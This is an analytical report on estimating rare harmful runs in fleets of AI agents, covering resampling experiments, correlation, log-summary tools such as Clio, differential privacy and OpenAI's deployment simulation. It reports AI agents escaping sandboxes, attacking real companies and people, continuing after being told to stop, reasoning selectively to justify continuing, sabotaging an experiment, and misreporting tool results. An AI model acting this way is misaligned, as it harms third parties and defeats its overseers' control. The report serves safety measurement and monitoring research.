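Anthropic's other simulated tests are evidence against the view that Mythos 5 is simply a dangerous model and that the variation therefore lies between models rather than between copies. One set gave the agent ordinary programming work that it could not finish without probing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox, the sealed environment in which it runs. Another recreated part of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

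| Model | Hacking exercise with no permitted solution | Attempted sandbox escape | Attack on simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Mythos 5's results ranged from 0% to 82% with the same weights. The order of the models also changed. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Sonnet 4.6 in the hacking exercise but never tried to leave its sandbox, while Sonnet 4.6 tried in most runs. Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact order, because the results depend on how its auditor works. Still, a single risk score for each model would not fit most of the results in this table.

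### Which differences change behaviour

Many differences between deployments have no effect on p. Researchers find the ones that do by resampling. They return to a chosen point in a recorded run, change something in the model's input text, and let the model continue from there many times.

Anthropic reran Opus 4.7 from the point where it had found the real company. With the record of the run unchanged, the model went on to access or attack the company's systems in about 69% of continuations. Adding a registration record of a years-old business, which made the target look more real, barely changed the rate (67%). A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and most of those cases were harmless reading of pages and data. A firm note from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 had recognised all along that the company was real but assumed it was part of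 the exercise, so only information about permission made a difference.

Evidence changed Mythos 5's behaviour less. When given stronger evidence that it was on the real internet, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of continuations, up from about 11%, but it kept acting outside its sandbox in about 45% of them. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary that the model carried forward in the most serious of AISI's runs. After 16 edits indicating that the target was a real person unconnected with the exercise, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

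For Opus 4.7, the useful way to divide a fleet into groups with similar risks is by whether somebody has made the limits of the agent's permission clear. Dividing it by whether the agent has identified the system as real seems obvious, but here it would have produced groups with almost the same risk. A developer could hardly have known which division to use without running the experiment.

The same instruction can have different effects in two runs. Anthropic inserted a message telling Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task. When the message was the last thing the model had read, it stopped at once in 90% of continuations. When the model had taken one more turn after the message, it stopped in 55%, and after three turns it stopped in 40%. These cases would look identical in a log that records only whether an operator gave the instruction.

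Context also changed how Mythos 5 read evidence. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled about 1% that way. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning the model interpreted evidence selectively in ways that justified continuing.

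### Chance within one set of circumstances

Copies of the same model can act differently in the same circumstances, because a model normally picks each word at random according to the probabilities it has computed. For example, late in its run, the research model recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of bounds and ended its attack. In its July report, Anthropic saw this as a hopeful sign that newer models might respond better, but cautioned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

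When Anthropic later resampled the same moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations. About 19 in 20 copies with the same history and evidence would have carried on for at least ten actions, so the original run's encouraging ending was probably luck.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues ran whole scenarios repeatedly instead of resuming them partway. In one, an agent at a fictional AI laboratory had to carry out an experiment it had objected to. Over 20 runs per model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment without permission 19 times, Claude Opus 4.8 five times and Opus 4.7 twice. Some of the variation between runs comes from the simulated colleagues, who were played by another AI model. Twenty runs are also too few to estimate these rates precisely. Two out of 20, for example, is compatible with a true rate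 anywhere from about 3% to 30%.

A chance difference early in a run can affect what the model does later, because each sentence it writes becomes part of the text it continues from. Anthropic tested this by writing the start of the research model's next thought. The model backed off in 100% of continuations when the thought began with the claim that the situation was real, in 14% when the opening was neutral, and in none when it began with the claim that the internet was simulated. Two copies that start with identical instructions, tools and tasks can therefore become more or less likely to cause harm because of a sentence that one of them happened to write.

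Resampling is also imperfect, because the replayed history already contains harmful actions, which may encourage more of them, and because Anthropic relied on AI graders whose decisions nobody could check in full. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage.

Extending the 5.5% to a longer run also depends on how correlated the model's decisions are, which Anthropic doesn't know. If each stretch of ten actions gave the research model an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have stopped within 100 actions 43% of the time and within 500 actions 94% of the time. If the decisions were perfectly correlated, so that a copy that carried on once would always carry on, the figure would stay at 5.5% however long the run lasted.

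### Why a million runs are fewer than a million trials

Runs can also be correlated with each other, and in this respect the similarity of copies makes a fleet harder to predict. If copies of one model share a flaw and something exposes it in many places at once, they may well make the same mistake on the same morning, which rarely happens among drivers insured by the same company.

In the earlier example, a million independent runs with an average harm probability of 1 in 10,000 produced 100 harmful ones on average, with a standard deviation of 10. Now suppose that the runs fall into groups of m, and that the outcomes of any two runs in the same group have a correlation of r. The variance of the total, which is the square of its standard deviation, then grows by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

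design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r.

The 1 is each run's own variance. Each of the m − 1 other runs in its group adds a share r, because runs in the same group tend to go wrong together.

For groups of 100 runs with a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. The expected number of harmful runs is still 100, but the standard deviation rises from 10 to about 24. The million runs therefore estimate the harm rate only as precisely as about 168,000 independent runs would (1,000,000 / 5.95).

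A much smaller correlation makes harmful runs even harder to forecast if it extends across the whole fleet. Imagine that in one month out of eleven, a fault common to every deployment causes about 1,100 harmful runs, and the other ten months have none. The average is still 100 a month. Any two runs have a correlation of only about 0.001, but with m equal to a million, the design effect is about 1,001 and the standard deviation is 316. The million runs give about as much information as 1,000 independent ones, and a hundred times as many runs would add hardly any more, because the number of effective trials can never exceed 1/r. This undermines the insurer's argument that forecasts get steadily better as a fleet grows.

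Correlation between harmful runs makes next month's total harder to forecast when the shared cause changes, for example when a new version of the model is released. In fleet B, the shared cause was a faulty permission setting in 100 deployments. A harmful run made another in the same deployment much more likely, but the monthly total was steady because the same 100 deployments stayed dangerous.

Anthropic's account of how it trained Mythos 5 gives an example of such a cause. The company trained two versions, one of which had practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where only accepting failure was rewarded. Anthropic released the other version, which employees found more usable, so every copy of Mythos 5 lacks that practice. It now considers leaving out those exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misbehaviour.

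Anthropic's seven harmful runs do not yield a value for r, but their common origin makes the true average much more uncertain. If the seven were independent, they would be compatible with a true average of about 3 to 14 harmful runs per 481 million. If the misconfiguration makes them a single event, the data are compatible with an average of 0.03 to 5.6 such events per 481 million runs. The ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound is then more than forty times as large.

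AISI's runs influenced one another directly. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Treating Mythos 5's 43 runs as independent would put its true rate of unsanctioned action between about 11% and 35%, but the real uncertainty must be greater because the runs affected one another.

Using several models reduces the correlation, but perhaps by less than an operator would hope. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven Anthropic and OpenAI models they compared often continued an attack in situations where they said, when asked directly, that it would harm real people. The result depended partly on how the researchers worded the question. But similar headlines can make different companies' failures seem more alike than they are. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National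 Cyber Security Centre, notes in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta connected their tests to the internet by accident, and AISI did so on purpose. In his view, the incidents had a lack of monitoring in common.

Correlation also affects how a developer should collect evidence. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 at various points in its run, it noted that asking again at the same points would add little precision, because the answers were highly correlated. Similarly, if r is 0.05, 100 runs from each of ten deployments estimate the average about as precisely as 168 independent runs would, while one run from each of 1,000 deployments gives the precision of 1,000 independent runs. But with only one run per deployment, the developer can't tell whether the deployments differ.

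## What log summaries discard and which records keep rare cases

Suppose the bank's coding agent takes 400 actions to upgrade a payment library. On action 312 it gets stuck and asks for help on a public forum, pasting in an error report that contains the database password. The upgrade still works, and the agent reports success. The full log contains both the password and the forum's address, but a fleet summary that the developer computes from the log probably contains neither.

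### One run's path through a summary

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Anthropic Insights under its original name, Clio. Anthropic built it for chatbot conversations and has since used it on coding agents as well. Clio samples conversations, extracts a few features from each, groups similar conversations, drops groups that are too small, and writes a description of each remaining group.

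A 1% sample of runs has a 1% chance of including the bank's run. If 100 runs in the fleet had leaked a password, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. If the developer samples actions instead, as Anthropic did in its study of tool calls, a 1% sample has a 98% chance of including something from the bank's run, because the run has 400 actions. But the chance of including action 312 is still 1%, and the other 399 actions look harmless.

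A search can also miss runs because nobody included them in the collection. Anthropic's first search for its break-ins missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff found the set weeks later, while gathering transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and it contained a fourth incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a worse gap. An internal setting that switched off the filters also switched off their logging, so reviewers received no record of flagged messages. Because Anthropic had kept the raw transcripts and not only a count of flags, it could still have Claude Sonnet 5 reread every human message from the period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams.

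Clio next reduces each conversation to a few features, called facets. Software counts some of them, such as the number of turns, and a model supplies others by giving short answers to questions such as what task the user wanted done. For the bank's run, that answer would be something like "upgrade a payment library", which is accurate but omits the leak. The facets would include the leak only if someone had thought to ask, for example, whether the agent sent anything outside the company.

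Asking about every possible problem doesn't solve this. Anthropic warns that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in each conversation, Claude will find one, however small, so it recommends always allowing an answer such as "nothing notable". Without that option, the bank's leak would be one complaint among many about harmless runs.

To group the conversations, Clio converts one of the written features into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then places each conversation in the group with the nearest centre. The bank's run would join the other library upgrades. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio put 94% in the right broad category and about 1,170 in the wrong one. Such a test is weak evidence of where a one-in-a-million conversation would go. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge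 that the grouping can work badly for rare topics.

A run that resembles no other may end up in a group of its own. In an example from *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026), agents decided whether to grant access to a system. Their answers fell into one group of 58, one of 37 and three groups with a single answer each, which the analysis "treated as negligible". That was reasonable because the aim was to learn what generally separated successful runs from failed ones, but someone looking for rare harm would start with those three answers.

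Clio's minimums for conversations and accounts would remove all three. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on Clio, gives 50 chats as an example of a minimum. Anthropic's recent pilot studies each covered 250,000 conversations, so that minimum would hide any group that makes up less than 1 in 5,000 of a study's conversations. The minimum number of accounts can remove even common failures. If one customer's agent leaked passwords in 1,000 runs and nobody else's did, Clio would drop the group because it came from a single account.

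Anthropic merges some small groups instead of dropping them, so a published group may combine unrelated activities. It also plans to raise the minimums substantially, after outside testers linked one group to a popular open-source project. Readers can occasionally use subtraction to learn that a hidden case exists, but not which conversation it was. In an example from Anthropic, a table describes 100 conversations as 70% "low" frustration and 29% "medium", so the remaining one must have been "high".

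In the last step, a model reads a few conversations from each group and describes what they have in common. If the group contains 1,000 library upgrades and the model reads 50, it has a 5% chance of seeing the bank's run. The run also had only a 1% chance of being sampled, so the overall chance is 1 in 2,000. Even if the model reads the run, it is instructed to look for common themes and leave out private information, so it should omit a password posted on a forum, which is both unusual and private.

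Average scores for a group can also hide rare cases. In its study of tool calls, Anthropic had Claude rate the risk of each action from 1 to 10 and averaged the ratings within each group. If 999 actions score 1 and one scores 10, the average is 1.009. The highest group average Anthropic listed was 6.0, for actions that built hidden code to steal access keys, and it believes many of those actions came from tests.

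Descriptions can also exaggerate. Anthropic found that they tend to emphasise a group's most worrying members and that Claude may label a correct answer "overconfidence" because it lacked a hedge. About 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their group's description, and two analyses of the same data produce different groups. The company therefore advises against using a group's size to measure how common a harm is, so the groups are a poor basis even for forecasting the number of harmful runs. Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio is not useful for finding rare but serious patterns, "such as a single example of extreme misuse".

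### Newer systems that keep more of each run

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes a second Anthropic system, which monitors for misuse when Claude operates a computer. Each interaction can contain hundreds of thousands of words and images. One model call condenses it into a few hundred words covering the user's intent and any effects in the real world. Another call takes hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and describes the overall pattern.

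The report cites the interactions it relies on, so a reviewer can read the originals. The bank's run would be more likely to surface here than in Clio, because the system's questions cover real-world effects and it does not require 50 similar cases. It can also catch harms that nobody listed in advance. For example, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions did not mention them. Anthropic can keep this much detail because only its safeguards team uses the system, under the same access rules as for the original text.

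Staff compared summaries with the originals and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether an interaction was harmful. These figures are averages over a varied sample, so the share of incomplete summaries could be much higher than 2% among runs like the bank's, where the summary has to keep one action out of 400.

*Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system from the company Rival that processes every run instead of a sample. Taxi splits each run into steps, computes an embedding for each step and keeps the full text in a searchable database. It can do this for every run because no language model has to read each step. Action 312 would have its own record, and an engineer could find it by searching for the forum's address or for text resembling a password, but would have to think of that search first. Taxi's groups alone would probably not reveal the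 leak, since the forum post might be grouped with other posts asking for help. Dar also notes that old categories may not fit new behaviour and that Taxi still needs extra work to handle systems of several agents.

*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that builds its categories from the runs themselves. Several cooperating AI agents read runs and list the behaviours they find, stopping when further reading adds nothing new. Across six collections of runs, the lists included 73–91% of the failure types that human annotators had identified, and some that the annotators had missed. The lists also helped predict which runs would fail, and worked better than a language model that simply judged the runs, whether or not it was given examples.

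That is evidence that summaries can help predict single runs, at least for failures common enough to appear on the list. The stopping rule makes rare failures easy to miss. If a failure occurs in 1 in 10,000 runs and the agents stop after 300, there is a 97% chance that they never saw it.

### What a formal privacy guarantee rules out

Clio protects privacy with model instructions and minimum group sizes, but neither provides a mathematical guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* shows that an attacker can plant conversations that cause Clio to reveal information about another user's conversation. Anthropic considers this attack impractical against its published studies because the attacker would have to guess the sampling period and research question in advance.

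Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, built a similar system at Google with a guarantee called differential privacy. Urania adds random noise to its group centres, group sizes and keyword counts, skips groups whose noisy size is too small, and writes its descriptions from the keywords alone. Let M be the whole procedure that turns a log into a summary, and let x and x′ be two logs that are identical except that one has an extra record. M is differentially private, with parameters ε and δ, if for every such pair and every set E of possible summaries

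Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

When ε and δ are small, adding or removing one record hardly changes which summary comes out.

This limits what anyone can learn about the bank's run. Imagine an analyst who has a test for deciding, from the summary alone, whether the run is in the log. Let E be all the summaries for which the test answers yes. If the run is absent, the test still answers yes with some probability a, its false-alarm rate. If the run is present, the probability of a yes is the test's power. Putting these into the definition gives

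power ≤ a × e^ε + δ.

For a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, ε = 1 and δ = 0, the power is at most 0.1% × 2.718, or 0.27%, so the test would miss the run at least 997 times in 1,000. No analyst or computer can do better, because the inequality holds for every possible E. But the protection weakens quickly as ε grows. The limit is 15% at ε = 5 and exceeds 100% at ε = 7, where it no longer constrains the test.

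The guarantee protects one record, which in Urania is one conversation. Applying the inequality k times extends it to k records, and with δ = 0 the limit becomes a × e^(kε). With ε = 1, a test for five runs together could have up to 15% power, and for seven runs the formula no longer limits the power at all. Razeghi (2026), in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, points out that Urania therefore gives no fixed protection to a user with many conversations. His system, DP-SPIN, can add up everything a user contributes and scale the total down to a fixed maximum before adding noise. The 0.27% limit can then apply to a whole customer, however many runs that customer makes.

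This choice affects which failures a developer's published summaries can reveal. A deployment that fails repeatedly may still show up if the guarantee covers single runs, but if it covers whole customers, that deployment is as well hidden as one that failed once. A fault that 100 customers share, like the permission setting in fleet B, could be visible either way.

The limit applies to detecting whether a particular run is in the log, not to learning general patterns from it. If a private summary shows that agents often leak passwords when they paste error reports into forums, the bank can use this to judge the risk of its next run, even if its own runs were never in the data. The limit also doesn't apply to a developer who still has the raw log, because the developer can publish a private summary and still search the raw log.

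Razeghi also points out that the groups an algorithm finds in the data change from one analysis to the next, so a developer can't easily compare this month's with last month's. DP-SPIN instead counts concepts from a list fixed in advance. That makes trends easier to follow, but a new kind of harm won't be on the list.

### Patterns that no single run shows

Some harm is visible only across many runs. Tamkin and colleagues report that Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were automated and working together to abuse the service, and removed them.

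Anthropic also used Clio to find many accounts using the same complicated prompt for sexual role-play, and several accounts reselling access to Claude. For this kind of safety work, Anthropic switches off the minimum group sizes used for the published summaries and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results back to accounts.

Groups can also show where a monitor of single conversations fails. Anthropic compared how often its safety filters flagged the conversations in each group with how worrying a model rated them. The two measures agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71 across groups, but the filters often missed translations of sexually explicit text and wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. A developer could make the same comparison for agents and use the result to improve its monitor of single runs.

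All of these discoveries involved many similar conversations. The password leak at the bank happened only once, so grouping conversations will not reveal it as a pattern.

### Figures that keep more of the tail

A table of how many deployments had one, two or three harmful runs takes up almost no space and can distinguish fleet A from fleet B. But someone has to recognise each harmful run first. The bank's agent reported success, so the table would record its run as harmless.

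Quantiles, such as the 99.9th percentile, don't require anyone to recognise harm, but they need a measure that comes in degrees. If a log records only "harm" or "no harm", the 99.9th percentile is "no harm" unless more than 1 run in 1,000 causes harm. Quantiles are more useful for measures such as running time, the amount of money an agent moves or the number of messages it sends outside the company. They also need a lot of data, since only ten runs in a sample of 10,000 lie above the 99.9th percentile.

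A change in the mix of users can also move a quantile. The 99.9th percentile of Claude Code's working time nearly doubled, then fell somewhat from mid-January 2026. Anthropic suspects it fell partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February and partly because people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. The percentile alone can't show whether any user had become more cautious.

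Variance within each type of task is another candidate. With graded scores, it distinguishes a system that is always mediocre from one that is usually excellent but sometimes terrible. It adds nothing if runs are recorded only as harmful or harmless, because the variance can then be calculated from the average harm rate p̄ as p̄(1 − p̄).

Boston and colleagues expected variance to reveal errors in their auditing experiment. They created a set of ten financial documents for each of 120 fictional manufacturers. For 100 of the companies, they also made a second version of the set with one planted error, such as a wrong total or an impossible date. The system processed all 220 sets, and the monitors produced 10,453 findings, of which 10,210 were minor and 243 critical. The researchers sent only the critical findings to people, which cut the number to review by a factor of 43.

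That reduction is less impressive than it sounds. Of the 243 critical findings, 220 were the same false alarm, raised once per run because the test software counted hidden system files as documents. The other 23 came from a monitor that flags a run when the amount of information it extracts is more than two standard deviations below that of other runs. If the scores followed a bell curve, about five of 220 runs would cross that threshold by chance. The "critical" label also depended only on which monitor raised the finding, regardless of what went wrong in the run.

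Variance did not help the monitors distinguish documents with planted errors from clean ones. Almost all the minor findings, about 46 per run, arose because the system treated every document as an invoice. On this evidence, a person who reviewed all 243 critical findings would have identified the runs with planted errors no better than chance.

The researchers point out that the fault masked every error because it affected all documents in the same way. A fault that appeared only in long documents, for example, would hide errors in those and leave the rest detectable. The researchers expect variance to become more informative after the system is repaired, but they have not tested this. The monitors correctly showed that the system was misreading its documents, which was the most urgent problem.

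### Choosing which runs to read

A developer that can read only a small part of its log can find more harmful runs by reading a high-risk group than by reading at random. Suppose 100 of 100 million runs were harmful, and 90 of those came from a known high-risk group of 100,000 runs, perhaps those in which an agent could both read passwords and post to the internet. If the developer reads 100,000 runs at random, it will find 0.1 harmful runs on average, so it will usually find none. If it reads the high-risk group instead, it will find 90, assuming the reader recognises every harmful run.

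The runs it has read are no longer typical of the fleet, so it can't apply their harm rate directly to the whole fleet. Suppose it reads the whole high-risk group and another 100,000 runs chosen at random from the other 99.9 million. Among these 200,000 runs, it finds at least 90 harmful ones. Applying that rate to the whole fleet would give an estimate of at least 45,000 harmful runs, 450 times the true number.

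The correction is to sample each group separately, which statisticians call stratified sampling, and then weight each group by its size. If a group has N runs and the developer finds h harmful ones among the n it reads, the group contributes (N / n) × h to the estimated total. With two groups, the estimate is

total = (N₁ / n₁) × h₁ + (N₂ / n₂) × h₂.

The developer counts each harmful run in the high-risk group once, because it has read the whole group, and each one in the other sample 999 times. About 99% of the time, it will find none in the other sample and estimate a total of 90. About 1% of the time, it will find one and estimate 1,089. These estimates average the correct 100, with a standard deviation of about 100. Reading 200,000 runs at random would also give the correct average, but the standard deviation would be about 224, and the developer would find an average of only 0.2 harmful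 runs.

Stratified sampling is therefore much better for finding harmful runs and moderately better for counting them, but it gives little assurance that the other runs are harmless. If 100,000 ordinary runs contain no harmful ones, the harm rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000 at the usual 95% confidence level, which would mean about 3,000 harmful runs among 99.9 million.

All of this depends on knowing the risky group. Without that knowledge, the developer would have to read about 3 million random runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful run. A single case doesn't identify the group. The bank's run was long and involved payments, and the agent had access to a password and could post to a forum. Any of these features might be the one that defines the risky group.

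Reading equal numbers of runs from every type of task helps a little, because it covers small groups more heavily than random sampling does. Suppose the fleet has 100 types of task, and the risky one has 100,000 runs while each of the others has about a million. Reading 1,000 runs of each type would find 0.9 harmful runs on average, nine times as many as reading 100,000 at random. But dividing the runs by something unrelated to risk, such as country, brings the average back to 0.1.

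A more promising approach is to start from a harmful run discovered another way, such as through a customer's complaint, and search the whole log for runs that share its features. This requires the developer to have kept the text of the runs, not only their summaries.

### Reports of single incidents

Some records are meant to preserve single cases. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes incidents one by one. It includes 24 from public documents, and METR believes most of these happened in real use. The reports that Anthropic publishes alongside its models are the source for 21 of them, and an OpenAI blog post is the source for the other three. Two more incidents came from companies that asked to remain anonymous.

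Such a list can show what kinds of harm are possible but not how often they happen, because nobody knows how many runs it was drawn from or how many incidents are missing. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and included only those that looked most interesting in a quick review. The list has 13 public cases for Claude Mythos Preview, seven for Opus 4.7 and one for Opus 4.6. These numbers may reflect how much Anthropic wrote about each model as much as how the models behaved.

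*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that existing incident databases contain too little to explain why an agent caused harm. The databases depend on voluntary reports and public information, so they usually lack the agent's written reasoning. An investigator needs the log of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and information about its tools. In the bank's case, the log would show the forum post, the documentation would show whether the agent's instructions prohibited it, and the information about tools would show why the agent could reach the forum.

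These records help separate three kinds of cause. The model may have learned in training to ask strangers for help, the bank may have given it unnecessary access to the internet, or the agent may have overlooked the password in a long error report. Each cause would put a different set of other runs at risk. Ezell and colleagues point to aviation and healthcare, which collect detailed reports on accidents and near misses and use them to study single cases and look for patterns. When a harm is rare, there may be too few cases to show a pattern unless near misses are included.

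Laws, including in the European Union and China, have started to require reports of AI incidents. The third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for companies to report the chain of events that led to an incident and to analyse its root causes. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, the EU had not yet explained how companies should do that analysis or what information they should use. They propose that developers and operators keep detailed records and give them to investigators on request. Keeping logs also makes it possible to find incidents later that nobody noticed at the time, which a duty to report would miss.

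## Forecasting how often known failures will occur

A developer that has recorded past failures can try to forecast how often similar ones will occur after it releases a new model. The previous model's failure rates are one possible forecast, but the new model may behave differently. Traditional safety tests can't supply the rates, because testers choose prompts that are likely to cause trouble. A model that fails on 10% of such prompts might fail in one ordinary conversation in 10,000 or one in a million.

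*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method for forecasting failure rates directly. Its results are the strongest evidence so far that data from a whole fleet can predict the fleet's future failures. The most thorough test used ordinary ChatGPT conversations, so most of the rates below are per reply rather than per run.

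### How deployment simulation works

The method replays old conversations with the new model, in five steps.

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
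4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, fixes a grading prompt for each kind, and has a model grade the replies. The share of replies that show a given failure is the forecast for that failure.
5. After release, the developer applies the same grading prompts to real conversations with the new model and compares the rates.

The method forecasts r(X), the failure rate of model X in real use. Its forecast is r(X → Y), the failure rate when X answers conversations taken from model Y's deployment.

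The new model writes only one reply per conversation, because the user wrote every later message in response to the old model. This method could miss a failure that builds up over several exchanges, although simulating more exchanges did not meaningfully improve the forecasts in OpenAI's preliminary experiments.

Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test, and models may behave differently when they recognise one. When researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For traditional tests, the figure was at least 98.9%.

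### The test on ChatGPT conversations

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations, held between August 2025 and March 2026, with four successive models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of failure, 11 of which were forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The data excluded business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

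The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use these later forecasts.

The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used difficult prompts, which are real conversations that OpenAI had selected because earlier models misbehaved in them. The other assumed that each failure would be as common as it was with the previous model.

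When the rate of a failure changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. These cases come from all three releases and cover only forbidden content, because OpenAI had no difficult prompts for the other failures. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties. Successive models all had perfect scores on the extremism prompts, so their scores could not predict the direction of change, even when extremist replies became nearly 18 times as common in real use.

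When rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5, predictions from the simulation were right in 8 of 14 cases and those from the difficult prompts in 9 of 14, about as good as tossing a coin. Often the rates barely changed. Unsafe replies about self-harm, for instance, went from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000.

The forecast rates were also close to the observed ones. Across 60 forecasts (20 failures for each of three models), the correlation between the two was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a doubling counts the same whether the failure is rare or common. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

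### Why the correlation overstates the gain

A correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it sounds, because some failures are a hundred times as common as others in every model. Anyone who knows that invented facts are common and extremist replies are rare will get a high correlation without knowing anything about the new model. In the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation's forecasts have a log-scale correlation of about 0.88 with the observed rates, while reusing GPT-5.2's rates gives about 0.87. Both methods have a median error of about a factor of 1.5.

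| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the tripling of misreported tool results almost exactly. It did worst on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The observed rate was 21 times the forecast, or 3,520 cases in 10 million replies instead of the expected 170. Reusing the old rate would have been wrong by a factor of only 3.2 and, unlike the simulation, would not have predicted an improvement.

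To compare the methods formally, the researchers scored each forecast by how surprising it made the outcome. If a method forecasts a rate q and K of N replies show the failure, its score is

−[K log q + (N − K) log(1 − q)] / N,

and a lower score is better. The simulation scored better than the old rates for 11 of the 20 failures, but its average score was slightly worse. The test of whether it was better overall gave p = 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur 66% of the time. There is thus no evidence of an overall gain over assuming that nothing changes.

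Most of the score comes from common failures. The simulation's large advantage on misreported tool results and its large disadvantage on invented facts cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference between the two methods. Extremist content hardly affects the average, although both methods underestimated its frequency by a factor of more than three. A method could therefore score well while being unreliable for the rarest failures on the list.

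Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat the old rates for 8 of the 11 failures whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the failures a developer most needs to know about. But that comparison favours the simulation, because it keeps only the cases in which the old rates turned out to be wrong, and nobody knows before release which cases those will be. For the nine failures whose rates changed less, the simulation did better in only three.

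The evidence that the simulation outperforms forecasts from difficult prompts is stronger but also limited. The simulation scored better for six of nine failures (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the difficult-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes. They report that the forecasts they registered before GPT-5.4's release were not significantly better than either simple method (p = 0.64 against the old rates and 0.13 against difficult prompts).

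### Separating bad simulation from changed traffic

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation doesn't reproduce real conditions, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running a second simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered conversations from its own deployment. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

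forecast / observed = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

The first ratio measures the effect of changed traffic, because only the conversations differ while the model and simulation stay the same. The second measures how faithful the simulation is, because it compares conversations from the same deployment under different conditions. If old conversations halve the estimated rate and an unrealistic simulation doubles it, the two errors cancel and the forecast is right by luck.

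The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. If it had been perfectly realistic, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since fixed it. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, the median error of the second ratio had fallen to a factor of 1.2.

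That is good news for the method, because a developer can improve its own software more easily than it can predict what its customers will do. But the result comes from models in one series, released a few months apart, with similar features. A bigger change could also change the mix of tasks, as in the earlier example where operators gave an upgraded agent riskier work. The fleet's harm rate nearly tripled in that example, though a perfect simulation on the old tasks would have forecast that it would halve.

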